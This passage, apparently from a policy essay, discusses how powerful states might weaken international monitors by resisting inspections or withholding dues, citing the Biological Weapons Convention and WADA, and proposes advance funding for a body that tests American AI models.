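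Powerful states would probably accept leniency first, since it only reduces their obligations, and resist discovery by outsiders, which leniency needs in order to work. The United States rejected mandatory visits under the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect company secrets. It can also weaken a monitor by withholding money, without leaving the system. Carveth (2026), in *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*, reports that the US government has not paid $11.4 million in dues to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) since 2023, and that WADA's risk committee now considers the agency's finances its biggest risk. A body that tested American AI models would be less vulnerable to this pressure with several years of funding paid in advance.
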